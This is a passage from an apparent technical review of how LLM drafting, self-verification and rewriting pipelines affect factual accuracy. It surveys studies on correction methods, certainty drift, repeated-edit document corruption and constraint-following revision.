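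*Enhancing Factual Accuracy and Citation Generation in LLMs via Multi-Stage Self-Verification* (García, Shi and Feng, 2025) describes another method, VeriFact-CoT, in which a model extracts the claims from its answer, writes questions about them, simulates a fact-check from memory, and revises the answer with citations. The paper reports 83% accuracy on complex factual questions, against 72% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Accuracy is 75% without the claim extraction, 78% without the simulated check, and 77% without the final revision. These results might suggest that a model can supply both the check and the evidence.

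These numbers should not be treated as evidence. The introduction refers to "our fabricated experimental results", which could be a slip, but the figures also don't fit the method. Without the final revision, the method returns essentially the first answer, so its accuracy should be close to the 72% baseline, not 77%. The citations are also simulated. The prompt calls for a plausible source, which might be a hypothetical web address, so a reader could mistake an invented reference for proof that someone had checked the claim.

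### Correcting a draft against documents

Retrieved documents can supply facts that the model never learned. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan, 2025) searches once, splits the draft into atomic claims, corrects the claims against the search results, and then revises the draft to match. In the paper's example, a draft biography of the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan gives his birthday as 12 March 1976, and the revision changes it to 20 March 1977.

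They applied the method to biographies that models had written from memory and to biographies written with the documents already in the prompt. Each score is the share of claims that Wikipedia supports.

| Model | From memory | From memory, then corrected | With documents | With documents, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7% | 79.8% | 90.2% | 91.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 80.0% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
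| Llama 3 8B | 51.1% | 82.6% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 78.9% | 88.2% | 93.4% | 93.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.6% | 94.7% | 92.7% | 92.9% |

Correcting drafts against retrieved documents raised the precision of the small models' closed-book biographies by more than 30 points, far more than any method without outside evidence achieved here. But for every model except GPT-4o, providing the documents before the model wrote worked better than using them to correct its draft. Correcting a draft that had been written with the documents added at most 1.3 points. If a search is possible, these results favour doing it before the draft. The scores may overstate the benefit of both uses of retrieval, because the searches could return the same Wikipedia articles that the scorer used.

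Li and Flanigan had to change the method for drafts written with documents, which were more accurate. When they corrected every claim in these drafts, the model introduced errors into claims that had been right. They therefore added a step that labels each claim true, false or not mentioned in the documents, and corrected only the false ones. For drafts from memory, this filter usually made the results worse because it blocked some needed corrections. The break-even rule predicts this pattern, because correcting fewer claims helps when most are already true but does more harm when many are false.

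The gains outside biographies were less certain. On 100 prompts that call for long factual answers, GPT-4o's precision rose after correction from 71.9% to 73.6% when the draft was written without documents, and from 82.9% to 83.0% when it was written with them. Both gains were well within the margin of error. Correction also took about three times as many tokens as writing a biography with documents and leaving it uncorrected.

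A model can miss errors in a draft even when the right document is in its prompt. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied questions about company accounts in *When Self-Verification Hurts*. In one of their examples, a draft takes two real figures from a filing but attaches each to the wrong accounting term. A model asked to verify the draft finds both figures in the filing and approves the draft.

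They compared five ways of revising such answers, using three open models with 8 to 24 billion parameters. The models had the same evidence when drafting and revising. The researchers listed the facts that a complete answer had to state correctly, then counted how many the revision recovered and how many it damaged. An omitted fact counted as missing, so the measure reflects coverage of the required facts more than precision. The last column applies the formula c/(c + d) to the average rates to estimate roughly how good a draft can be before revision stops helping.

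| Method | Missing or wrong facts recovered (c) | Correct facts damaged (d) | Break-even draft score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general check | 8.1% | 6.7% | 55% |
| Three checks and a majority vote | 9.8% | 5.5% | 64% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 11.7% | 4.8% | 71% |
| RARR | 13.8% | 2.4% | 85% |
| Calibrated Answer Repair | 14.6% | 2.1% | 87% |

RARR, a method from 2023, checks individual claims against evidence and limits how much of the text the model may change. Guo and colleagues' own method, Calibrated Answer Repair, first estimates how much of the draft is missing or wrong, and leaves the draft alone if the estimate is below the break-even point. Otherwise it tells the model what kind of mistake to look for and where, and allows only an addition or a local replacement. In tests that removed parts of the method, pointing to the evidence and restricting the edit accounted for most of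 the gain.

Even the best method recovered only about one in seven of the missing or wrong facts. The methods differ more in how much damage they do, and the safer ones make small edits. But these rates don't transfer reliably to other tasks. In Li and Flanigan's test, RARR lowered the precision of GPT-3.5's document-based biographies from 93.4% to 85.5%. A pipeline's corrective pass should return a short list of changes to particular claims, because a model that rewrites the whole panel to fix one date may get other claims wrong.

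### Another model as the checker

A different model might detect errors that the writer misses. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempt 100 olympiad maths problems, and it got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | Final accuracy |
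|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini itself | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 0% | 52% |

When Gemini reviewed its own solutions, it caught the most errors but also rejected 18 of the 52 that were right. In revision, it kept the right answer in 15 of those cases and changed it to a wrong one in the other three. So few right answers were lost because Gemini usually didn't act on its own mistaken reviews, and a reviser that followed them more often would have done worse. The reviewer from another model family rejected only one right solution, and no right answer became wrong. Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems, didn't change any results.

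The sample is small, and the difference in final accuracy between Gemini's own reviews and gpt-oss-20b's could be due to chance. The difference in false rejections is much clearer. But a reviewer can try to derive the numerical answers to these problems, which isn't possible for most claims in a museum panel.

An outside model can also lower accuracy. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a Mistral model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its own wrong answers but changed 114 right ones to wrong, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was given Llama's solutions instead, it corrected 263 answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. A different model helps only if it is reliable where the writer is weak.

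A reviser has to judge whether a criticism is correct, whatever its source. Ekekezie (2026), in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?*, isolated this judgement by writing both the drafts and the criticisms in advance. In one example, a patient's dose of a drug has already been raised from 15 mg to 20 mg, and the draft recommends raising it to 25 mg. The instructions require the draft to name the previous dose, so that the patient can return to it if there are side effects. The draft correctly gives 20 mg, the dose before the new increase, but the critic objects that the patient's record lists 15 mg under "Previous Dose".

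Across six models at various levels of reasoning effort, the reviser sided with the mistaken critic in 1,310 of 4,200 trials, or 31%. GPT-5.2 without reasoning did so every time. Claude Opus 4.6 never did at two of its four settings, but it helped write the test material, so its results may be too favourable. More reasoning made a large difference for some models. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.156 to 0.942 on a score that combines accepting valid criticism and rejecting mistaken criticism, where 0.5 is chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored above 0.94 at both of its settings.

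Revisers made errors by rejecting correct criticism as well as by deferring to the critic. When the draft was wrong and the critic was right but didn't fully explain why, revisers rejected the criticism in 895 of 4,200 trials. In most of the wrong verdicts, the model had matched the word "previous" to the field with that label instead of working out which dose the patient would return to. Stating the meaning at each stage ("the dose in effect before this change") should prevent this mistake.

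The test uses only ten basic scenarios, all of which depend on the same word, so 31% isn't an estimate of how often revisers accept bad advice in general. The models also only judged the criticism and never revised the draft. Some that accepted the criticism might still have kept the right dose, as Gemini kept most of the right solutions it had rejected.

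## How rewriting changes facts

The fourth premise is that a constraint rewrite makes so few true claims false, if any, that the final text is still more accurate than a single-pass one. Most of the evidence is indirect. Researchers have measured changes in certainty and wording, and how documents change after many edits, but have seldom counted the true claims that one rewrite makes false.

### Five kinds of drift

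Drift takes at least five forms, and each needs only a small change to one sentence:

| Kind of drift | Draft | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Smallpox killed about three in ten of its victims and scarred most survivors. | Smallpox killed about three in ten of its victims. |
| Substitution | The last natural case was in Somalia. | The last natural case was in Ethiopia. |
| Addition | Edward Jenner tested his vaccine in 1796. | Edward Jenner tested his vaccine on his own son in 1796. |
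| Lost qualification | Vaccination usually left a scar. | Vaccination left a scar. |
| Changed certainty | The mineral holds roughly 1.5 percent water. | The mineral holds exactly 1.5 percent water. |

The water example comes from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026). The rewrite makes a more precise claim than the draft, with no new measurement to support it. If the mineral holds 1.49 percent water, the draft is right and the rewrite is wrong.

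Deletion mainly lowers coverage, and it isn't drift if the prompt lets the model drop facts to meet a word limit. An added detail may be true, but this one is false, because Jenner's first patient was his gardener's son. Lost qualifications and changes in certainty are the hardest to find with software, because the names, dates and figures can all stay the same.

Rewriting can also make claims less certain. Changing "exactly" to "roughly" makes a claim less informative but more likely to be true. A rewrite could therefore raise a text's factual precision while misleading readers about how strong the evidence is.

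### Why the changes go unnoticed

A sentence that names the wrong country is still grammatical, and readers tend to trust smooth prose. In *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026), participants read either an original text or a version that a model had retold 100 times in a row. Those who read the retold versions rated them as more credible and more polished but remembered fewer facts.

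To find facts that changed in the rewrite, someone has to read the draft and the final text side by side, and people often use a model to avoid that kind of work. In a pipeline, the draft is usually a file that nobody opens. Readers who have only the final version can't make the comparison.

An overstatement can then spread. Kaliutau cites a study of how newspapers covered health research. When a university's press release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate on that point.

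### Certainty after a single rewrite

*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on a single rewrite. Five models were given 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. They paraphrased each sentence, and also rewrote the findings in the style of The New York Times and the radiology sentences in plain language for patients. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, then judged whether the source or the rewrite expressed more certainty, without being told which was which. The table shows how often it found a difference.

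| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models raised certainty 1.5 to 3 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences, but Llama lowered it more often than it raised it on the radiology sentences. One radiologist had listed chronic lung disease as a possible explanation for a feature on an X-ray, and Qwen's paraphrase gave it as the cause.

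News style made things worse, especially for Claude and Gemini. They tended to open with phrases such as "Scientists have discovered", which leave little room for "may" or "suggests". A style rule in a constraint rewrite can therefore also change how certain the claims sound. Human journalism doesn't seem to explain the whole effect, since the same judge found a change in only 23.9% of the real news versions of these findings. But the journalists weren't following the same instructions, so the comparison is loose.

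These rates are high partly because the judge counted slight differences. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to make the same comparisons, and the participants agreed only weakly with each other (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge matched the average human rating better than a typical person did, so it is a reasonable tool for comparing tasks, but careful readers could disagree about many of the changes it counted.

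Larger models weren't reliably better. When rewriting in news style, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings, well below Haiku's rate, but GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version. When paraphrasing radiology sentences, the largest model tested from each of the three companies changed the certainty of between 18.6% and 27.4% of them.

Belem and colleagues also tested whole documents, which resemble a free draft more than single sentences do. The judge matched claims in 500 academic abstracts and 800 radiology reports with their counterparts in paraphrases, simplifications or summaries. The five original models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in abstracts, and of 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. In the abstracts, they increased certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they decreased it. Belem and colleagues tested the sentence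 comparisons against human judgement, but nobody has tested this matching procedure in that way.

A change in certainty doesn't necessarily make a claim false. If a draft says that a drug may cause headaches and the rewrite says that it does, the rewrite is false only if the drug doesn't cause them. So d, the share of true claims that a pass makes false, is probably much lower than these percentages. But the percentages show that rewriting often changes readers' impression of the evidence, even when it keeps every name and number.

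In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite claims from scientific papers to sound more convincing or more cautious, or insert a single word into them. The prompts for full rewrites asked the model to preserve the meaning. Four researchers read 282 of the results, covering every kind of change, and judged 81.8% consistent with the original. The share was lowest, at 74.5%, for claims the model had made to sound more convincing. Even when the model had added only a decorative word such as "noteworthy", the researchers judged one claim in ten inconsistent with the original.

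The researchers often disagreed about which claims had changed, and some of the changes were what the prompt had asked for. In a cautious rewrite, the model changed "46.6%" of participants to "approximately 46.6%", which is still true but makes an exact count look like an estimate. Wu and colleagues also had the model correct grammar and improve fluency, but they didn't include those rewrites in the human check. Those rewrites would have been a better guide to an ordinary constraint rewrite.

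### Edits that should have changed only the grammar

Correcting a text's grammar rarely requires changing its claims. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested grammar correction and four other kinds of revision on 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised them after receiving comments from an expert. Three models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) revised the same first drafts, so their changes could be compared with the students'.

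Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning with sentence embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar content. They reduced the lists to two dimensions, plotted each essay as a point, and drew an arrow from the first draft to the revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer and mostly pointed the same way, even when the prompt asked for minimal edits or only for grammar corrections.

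One of the grammar edits reversed a student's reason for doubting self-driving cars. The student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. In Claude Haiku's version, the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, so the reason no longer supports the conclusion. The edit also made the conclusion more certain by removing "perhaps", and added that the country would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

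This is only one example, and we can't tell from the maps how common such changes are. An embedding also responds to style, so a more formal version of an essay can move a long way without making any new claims. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns. Abdulhai and colleagues also compared word frequencies before and after a general revision, which doesn't measure changes to facts, and found that GPT-5 mini's revisions differed from the drafts nearly three times as much as the students' revisions did.

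The prompts may have caused some of the changes in content. In the main experiment, they included the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording and could reasonably be read as a request to improve the argument. But the shifts were no smaller when the researchers left the comments out. The results are good evidence that models can change more than a narrow instruction asks for, but they don't give a rate of factual errors.

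### Simplifying and shortening

The smallpox panel has to be simpler than the draft as well as shorter. The simplified scientific texts in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025) contain many marked errors, and loss of information is among the most common. The annotators reached only slight to fair agreement on which passages had an information error. A simpler text has to leave things out, and people disagree about which omissions are sensible and which are misleading.

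Simplifying a text can distort it less than paraphrasing it does. In Belem and colleagues' tests, four of the five models changed the certainty of radiology sentences less often when simplifying them for patients than when paraphrasing them. The sentences came from reports about individual patients, so the result may not apply to a popular account of history or science.

Ghafouri and Ferrara show which details a model is likely to drop when it shortens a text. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and marked 26 details in it, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges. They told Gemini 3 Flash to pass on "the important parts" of the article, then gave each output to a new call with the same instruction, for 100 calls in all. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details survived. Most losses came in the first 20 calls, after which the text hardly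 changed.

Names and places survived best, while evidence and hedges disappeared early. This can make a summary less accurate, because a deletion that looks harmless can change what the remaining words claim. For example, the article reports that a councilman who voted against the plan considered its timeline unrealistic. If a summary keeps the criticism but drops the councilman, one opponent's opinion reads as fact.

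In a related experiment, texts drifted towards moderate confidence, whatever their starting point. This partly agrees with Belem and colleagues' finding that models usually raise certainty, since tentative claims become more certain under either pattern. In their tests, four of the five models raised the certainty of at least half of the most tentative scientific sentences, and the models lowered the certainty of 20% to 50% of the most confident ones. The studies differ mainly on what happens to text that was already confident.

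### Models as judges of a rewrite

If people don't compare the versions, a model could. Kaliutau's audit, from November 2026, tested whether models detect a small change in meaning when the text around it has changed too. Kaliutau took 80 passages of 47 to 262 words and changed a single expression of possibility, frequency or precision in each, for example from "some streams" to "all streams".

The audit then compared three conditions:

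1. In the bare edit, the rest of the passage stayed as it was.
2. In the full rewrite, a model reworded every other sentence but kept the altered sentence word for word.
3. In the checklist condition, the judges saw the same full rewrite, with an instruction to check every factual claim, qualification, frequency and causal claim.

Four models judged whether each version preserved the meaning of the original. The correct answer was always no, because the planted change was in all three versions. To check that the judges could tell harmless edits from harmful ones, Kaliutau also showed them a copy of the original with only a heading added, and a text that directly contradicted the original. They accepted 909 of 924 copies with a heading and rejected every contradictory text.

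The planted changes were much harder to spot. These are the numbers of altered passages that each judge wrongly approved (the totals vary because some calls returned no usable verdict):

| Judge | Bare edit | Full rewrite | Full rewrite with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
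| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Among passages that received a verdict both as a bare edit and as a full rewrite, rewording the surrounding text raised the rate of wrong approvals by 23 to 60 percentage points. No judge rejected the full rewrite of a passage after approving its bare edit.

The judges sometimes noticed the change but approved it anyway. One passage said that people "often" mistake familiarity for understanding, and the altered version said "always". DeepSeek rejected the bare edit but approved the full rewrite, even though its explanation mentioned a "minor 'often' to 'always' shift". With the checklist, it rejected the same rewrite because of the change in frequency. In such cases the problem was the judge's standard, since a judge asked a general question about meaning seems to assess the meaning only in general terms.

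The checklist may look more effective than it is. A reviewer who didn't know the judges' verdicts read 24 of the full rewrites and found a possible change beyond the planted one in 20 of them. Judges using the checklist had to reject any added or dropped claim, so they may have rejected some passages for these other changes and missed the planted word. The only harmless edit in the test was a heading, so it is also unclear how many good paraphrases judges would reject when using the checklist.

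The figures in the table don't show how often rewriting causes drift, because Kaliutau deliberately inserted the errors. The review of 24 rewrites comes closer. Gemma was told to keep every factual claim and qualification, but it still seems to have changed something else in most of the passages. In one case it turned a tentative inference about the structure of the universe into a definite statement. But this was one person's reading of a small sample, and Gemma had to reword every sentence it could, which is far more rewriting than removing the word "virus" from a draft requires.

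### Twenty edits to the same document

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, recipes and fiction. To score complicated edits without writing a reference answer for each one, they paired every edit with its inverse. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new call, merges them back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original.

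Software compares the two versions with a separate scoring method for each field. For a recipe, it extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, so changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score but writing 0.2 kilograms doesn't. Each document went through ten of these round trips, or 20 edits. The table shows average scores for some of the models. A score of 100% means that the content didn't change. The last column gives the share of documents that lost at least 10 points in the first round trip.

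| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Large loss in first 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 13.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.2% | 74.9% | 66.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 77.2% |

The best three models had lost about 25% of the content after 20 edits. This is the study's best-known result, but it is the total loss, not the loss from a single rewrite. Dividing it by 20 gives 1.25 points per edit, which is too low for the early edits, because these models lost an average of 4.9 points in the first two. If both edits in the first round trip did equal damage, each preserved about 98% of the content for Gemini and 97% for the other two.

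Most round trips did almost no harm, so even that average is misleading. About 80% of the total damage came from a few round trips that each lowered a document's score by at least 10 points. Someone who checked a handful of edits could easily conclude that a model was safe and then see a serious failure in the next edit.

The type of error also changes as models improve. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest models kept it but got some of it wrong. In a recipe, for example, counting the ingredients easily reveals a missing one but not a wrong quantity.

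The test was harder than the last step of a pipeline in several ways. The prompts contained 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of irrelevant documents, and many of the edits reorganised the whole text, which caused more errors than local changes did. After two edits, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on documents of 1,000 tokens but 90.1% on documents of 10,000, and a draft for a museum panel would be closer to the shorter length. However, models did worse on ordinary prose than on code, so the average scores may overstate how well they would do on a text like the panel.

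Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test of long workflows with little human checking, and says real products can reduce the damage by verifying their results. The newest models tested date from early 2026, and there seem to be no results for their successors. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, so current models probably do better.

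### Translation chains

Repeated translation causes more obvious damage. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story was about a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds through Thai, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to £50,000". After ten, a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock had fallen from it. By the hundredth round, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after an explosion.

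Mohamed and colleagues broke each text into atomic claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original, so the score measures faithfulness to that text. When Llama 3.1 8B translated news articles, claims disappeared or changed about four times as fast through Thai as through French. In the most complicated chain, which passed through four other languages each round, only about 5% of the claims still matched after ten rounds.

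Models also lose facts when they rephrase text without translating it. When they rephrased 30 articles in English, with instructions to preserve the full meaning, the text kept becoming less faithful for all 100 rounds. In translation, more explicit instructions slowed the losses, and so did a lower temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. At a temperature close to zero, Llama lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then almost none. But Belem and colleagues found that the same setting made changes in certainty more common, so it may preserve facts without preserving the hedges around them.

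A 2026 follow-up, *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, examined those hedges directly by putting 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation, with 17 combinations of languages and models. Hedges such as "may" became rarer, while wording that points to evidence or presents a claim as established became more common. The prose also grew more formal, with fewer active verbs. The study counted types of words, so it can't show how many claims became false, but it found a change in the same direction as Belem and colleagues did.

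### From long chains to one rewrite

A single constraint rewrite has only one step and no translation, so the totals from these chains don't apply to it. But the first step often causes a disproportionate share of the damage. When Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase scientific sentences five times in a row, nearly all the changes in certainty appeared in the first paraphrase. In DELEGATE-52, the first tenth of the edits caused about a fifth of the best models' losses. But with radiology sentences, Claude Haiku had made 20% more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five, which is a reason to avoid a separate pass for each constraint.

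The risk also depends on how much of the text the constraint affects. Changing the reading level affects almost every sentence, while converting a list of facts to JSON requires no new wording. However, the student essays show that models may reword a text heavily even when they are allowed to change very little.

None of these experiments measures d directly. The early scores from DELEGATE-52 suggest a strong model from early 2026 damages 2% to 3% of the content in one edit. Wu and colleagues' annotators thought 18% of rewritten claims had changed, but many of those were probably still true. Reddy and colleagues' small models spoiled 16% to 27% of the right answers when they converted maths drafts to JSON. For a current model with a simple constraint, the lower end of these estimates seems most likely.

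Whether that is low enough depends on how much accuracy the free draft gained. The first section's example assumed a precision of 0.9 for the draft and 0.8 for single-pass writing. That gap is generous, since newer models seem to lose little accuracy when they follow a format as they write. If single-pass writing reached 0.88, the pipeline would be more accurate only if d were below about 2.2%, so a rewrite that made 3% of the true claims false would leave the text less accurate than single-pass writing.

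## Meeting the constraints without changing the facts

A 140-word rewrite can't be used as a 120-word panel, even if it preserves every claim. The third premise therefore also requires that a later pass meet the constraints. The number of attempts matters for accuracy because each new version could change a claim.

### Revising with exact error reports

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested revision under almost ideal conditions. A model wrote a text, a program listed every rule the text still broke, and the model revised it, up to eight times. Each of 19 models attempted 480 tasks of each of these kinds:

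- Exact-length tasks set a word count between 10 and 500, and a few words or phrases that had to appear.
- Lexical tasks required certain words, often at a given position or at the end of a sentence.
- Compositional tasks set the number of sentences, and either banned some words or limited the length of each sentence.

The table shows how often some of the models satisfied every rule at once.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, 2 revisions | Exact length, 8 revisions | Lexical, 8 revisions | Compositional, 8 revisions |
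|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 63.0% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 71.8% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7% | 48.0% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 25.8% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9% | 13.4% | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The best models can meet rules like these, but they rarely hit an exact word count on the first try. GPT-5.6 Sol's results imply an average of about 2.2 revisions per exact-length task. If each revision made 2% of the true claims false, about 4% would be false by the end, although most of the damage from repeated paraphrasing seems to occur in the first round. A limit such as "at most 120 words" should need fewer attempts, because many lengths satisfy it.

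Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one, even though the model had an exact list of its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues took some of these runs and removed the earlier drafts and reports from the prompt, leaving only the task, the current draft and its report. Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B then produced a new draft much more often, but only 21.7% and 8.3% of their runs succeeded. For some other models and tasks, removing the history increased repetition.

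More rounds didn't help much either. The researchers were able to extend 125 failed runs to 32 revisions, and only 12 of them then succeeded. Using a different model to revise looks more promising. Given the same starting drafts, Llama 3.1 8B met the exact length and word requirements in 76% to 85% of cases, while three other small models did so in 8% to 34%.

These success rates are weak evidence that the facts were preserved, because the only content check was whether the required words appeared. Jiang and colleagues later applied stricter conditions to two models' exact-length results. When the text also had to keep all its named entities, Llama 3.1 70B's success rate fell from 88% to 85% and Qwen3.7 Plus's fell from 43% to 31%. The rates fell to 42% and 19% when an automatic contradiction score wasn't allowed to rise. Even a tiny rise counted as a failure, so these last figures probably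 exaggerate the problem.

### Formats that go against a model's habits

Models would follow some format rules without being told to. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReFormBench*, separated these rules from corrections, which require a model to change its format. They had ten models answer 910 questions without format rules and recorded the format of each answer, such as whether it used bullet points or closed with an offer of more help. The models then answered the same questions under 5,000 sets of three format rules. A ban on bullet points counts as a correction only if the model used them in its first answer.

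The model writes each new answer from scratch, without its earlier one in the prompt. The benchmark therefore measures how reliably a model can depart from its usual format. Rewriting a finished draft to meet constraints could be easier or harder.

The best model, Kimi K3, obeyed all three rules in 82.8% of its answers, but its corrections were less consistent across different sets of rules. Gao and colleagues counted a group of corrections as successful only if the model made each one in every set of rules that included it. For groups of three, Kimi K3 succeeded 50.0% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 46.4%, and the weakest model 16.2%. A model that follows a rule in one prompt may therefore break it when the other rules change. The benchmark leaves out the easiest sets of rules, so failures should be less common in ordinary use.

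Qwen3.6-27B satisfied three rules together in 64.4% of cases, compared with an estimated 70.5% when it answered three times with one rule each. This gap isn't good evidence for a separate rewrite per constraint, because none of the separate answers had to satisfy the other two rules. Telling Qwen3.5-9B to list the rules, plan a minimal structure, add nothing that the user hadn't requested, and check the result raised the share of its answers that obeyed all three rules from 52.8% to 65.2%, with less compute than separate rewrites would need. Nobody checked whether the content of any of these answers was right.

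### What the rewriter should see

A rewriter can't preserve a detail it never receives. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of loss by splitting maths problems across several model calls. In the main pipeline, the first of four calls listed the quantities and the question, and each later call saw only the previous call's output. In the comparison, every call also saw the original problem.

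Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of competition maths problems in the restricted pipeline and 55.5% when every call included the problem. This 40.5-point difference was the largest in the main tests of 21 open models. The benefit came from the words of the problem rather than the longer prompt. On a set of school-style problems, adding a copy of the problem with nearly every word blanked out didn't help.

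Even so, Gemma did better with a single call, which solved 79.5%. In the comparisons where a single call clearly beat the restricted pipeline, showing the problem again typically recovered 63% of the gap.

Much of the loss came from the list. In a three-stage version, Bu and colleagues told the model to keep the quantities and "every relationship stated between them". Gemma's loss on competition maths fell from 36.5 points to 7.0, and the other eight models they tested all lost less. They also tried giving the problem to only one later call, which helped most when that call came just after the handoff that lost information. On competition maths, giving it to the call before that handoff was slightly worse than not giving it to any later call.

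A constraint rewrite should work from the whole free draft, not from a summary or a list of facts. If the first attempt fails, the next call needs the free draft again along with the failed version. Without the draft, it can't restore an exception that the first attempt dropped.

It may be safer to give source documents only to a later checking step, because they could lead the rewriter to add claims. These recommendations go beyond the evidence, which comes from maths. On the only other task that Bu and colleagues could measure cleanly, the losses were smaller in all four comparisons.

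### Instructions and protected claims

An instruction to preserve the facts is the weakest safeguard. It adds only a few tokens to the prompt but doesn't guarantee that the model will comply, and careless wording can weaken it further. *Better with Experience* (2026), which describes a system for writing health fact-checks, includes a prompt for cutting a note to a character limit. The prompt forbids new claims but includes the instruction "Do not change the factual meaning unless needed for brevity." This exception allows the model to change the meaning whenever the limit is hard to meet.

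A list of protected claims makes the instruction more specific. Before the rewrite, a model or program picks out the claims that must survive, and afterwards a check looks for each one. *PARSE* (2026), a method for cleaning documents before an AI agent reads them, does this with numerical and causal facts. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that exact values and exceptions are the first things to disappear when a model condenses a text, so they should have priority on the list.

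Each entry in the list should be a complete statement, for the same reason that Bu and colleagues' lists needed relationships. Otherwise, a rewrite could keep "Somalia" and "1977" but attach the year to the wrong event. The list must also be short enough to fit the word limit. If the plan ranks the facts by importance, it is a natural source for the list.

Names can be protected more strongly. *PANER* (2025) replaces each name with a placeholder for its type, such as person or location, before a model paraphrases the sentence. A program then checks that the number of placeholders hasn't changed. The placeholders prevent the model from misspelling names, but the check wouldn't detect two swapped countries because the count would stay the same.

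### Editing only marked spans

A stronger method is to let the model change only certain words and have a program copy the rest. *MemMend* (Shi and Li, 2026) uses this method to correct answers to questions about past conversations. The model proposes up to three replacements and quotes the exact words each one would replace. A program checks that each quoted passage occurs exactly once in the answer and that the cited evidence exists. It also limits how many words some corrections can add, such as six for a missing qualifier. If two proposals in a row are invalid, the old answer stays.

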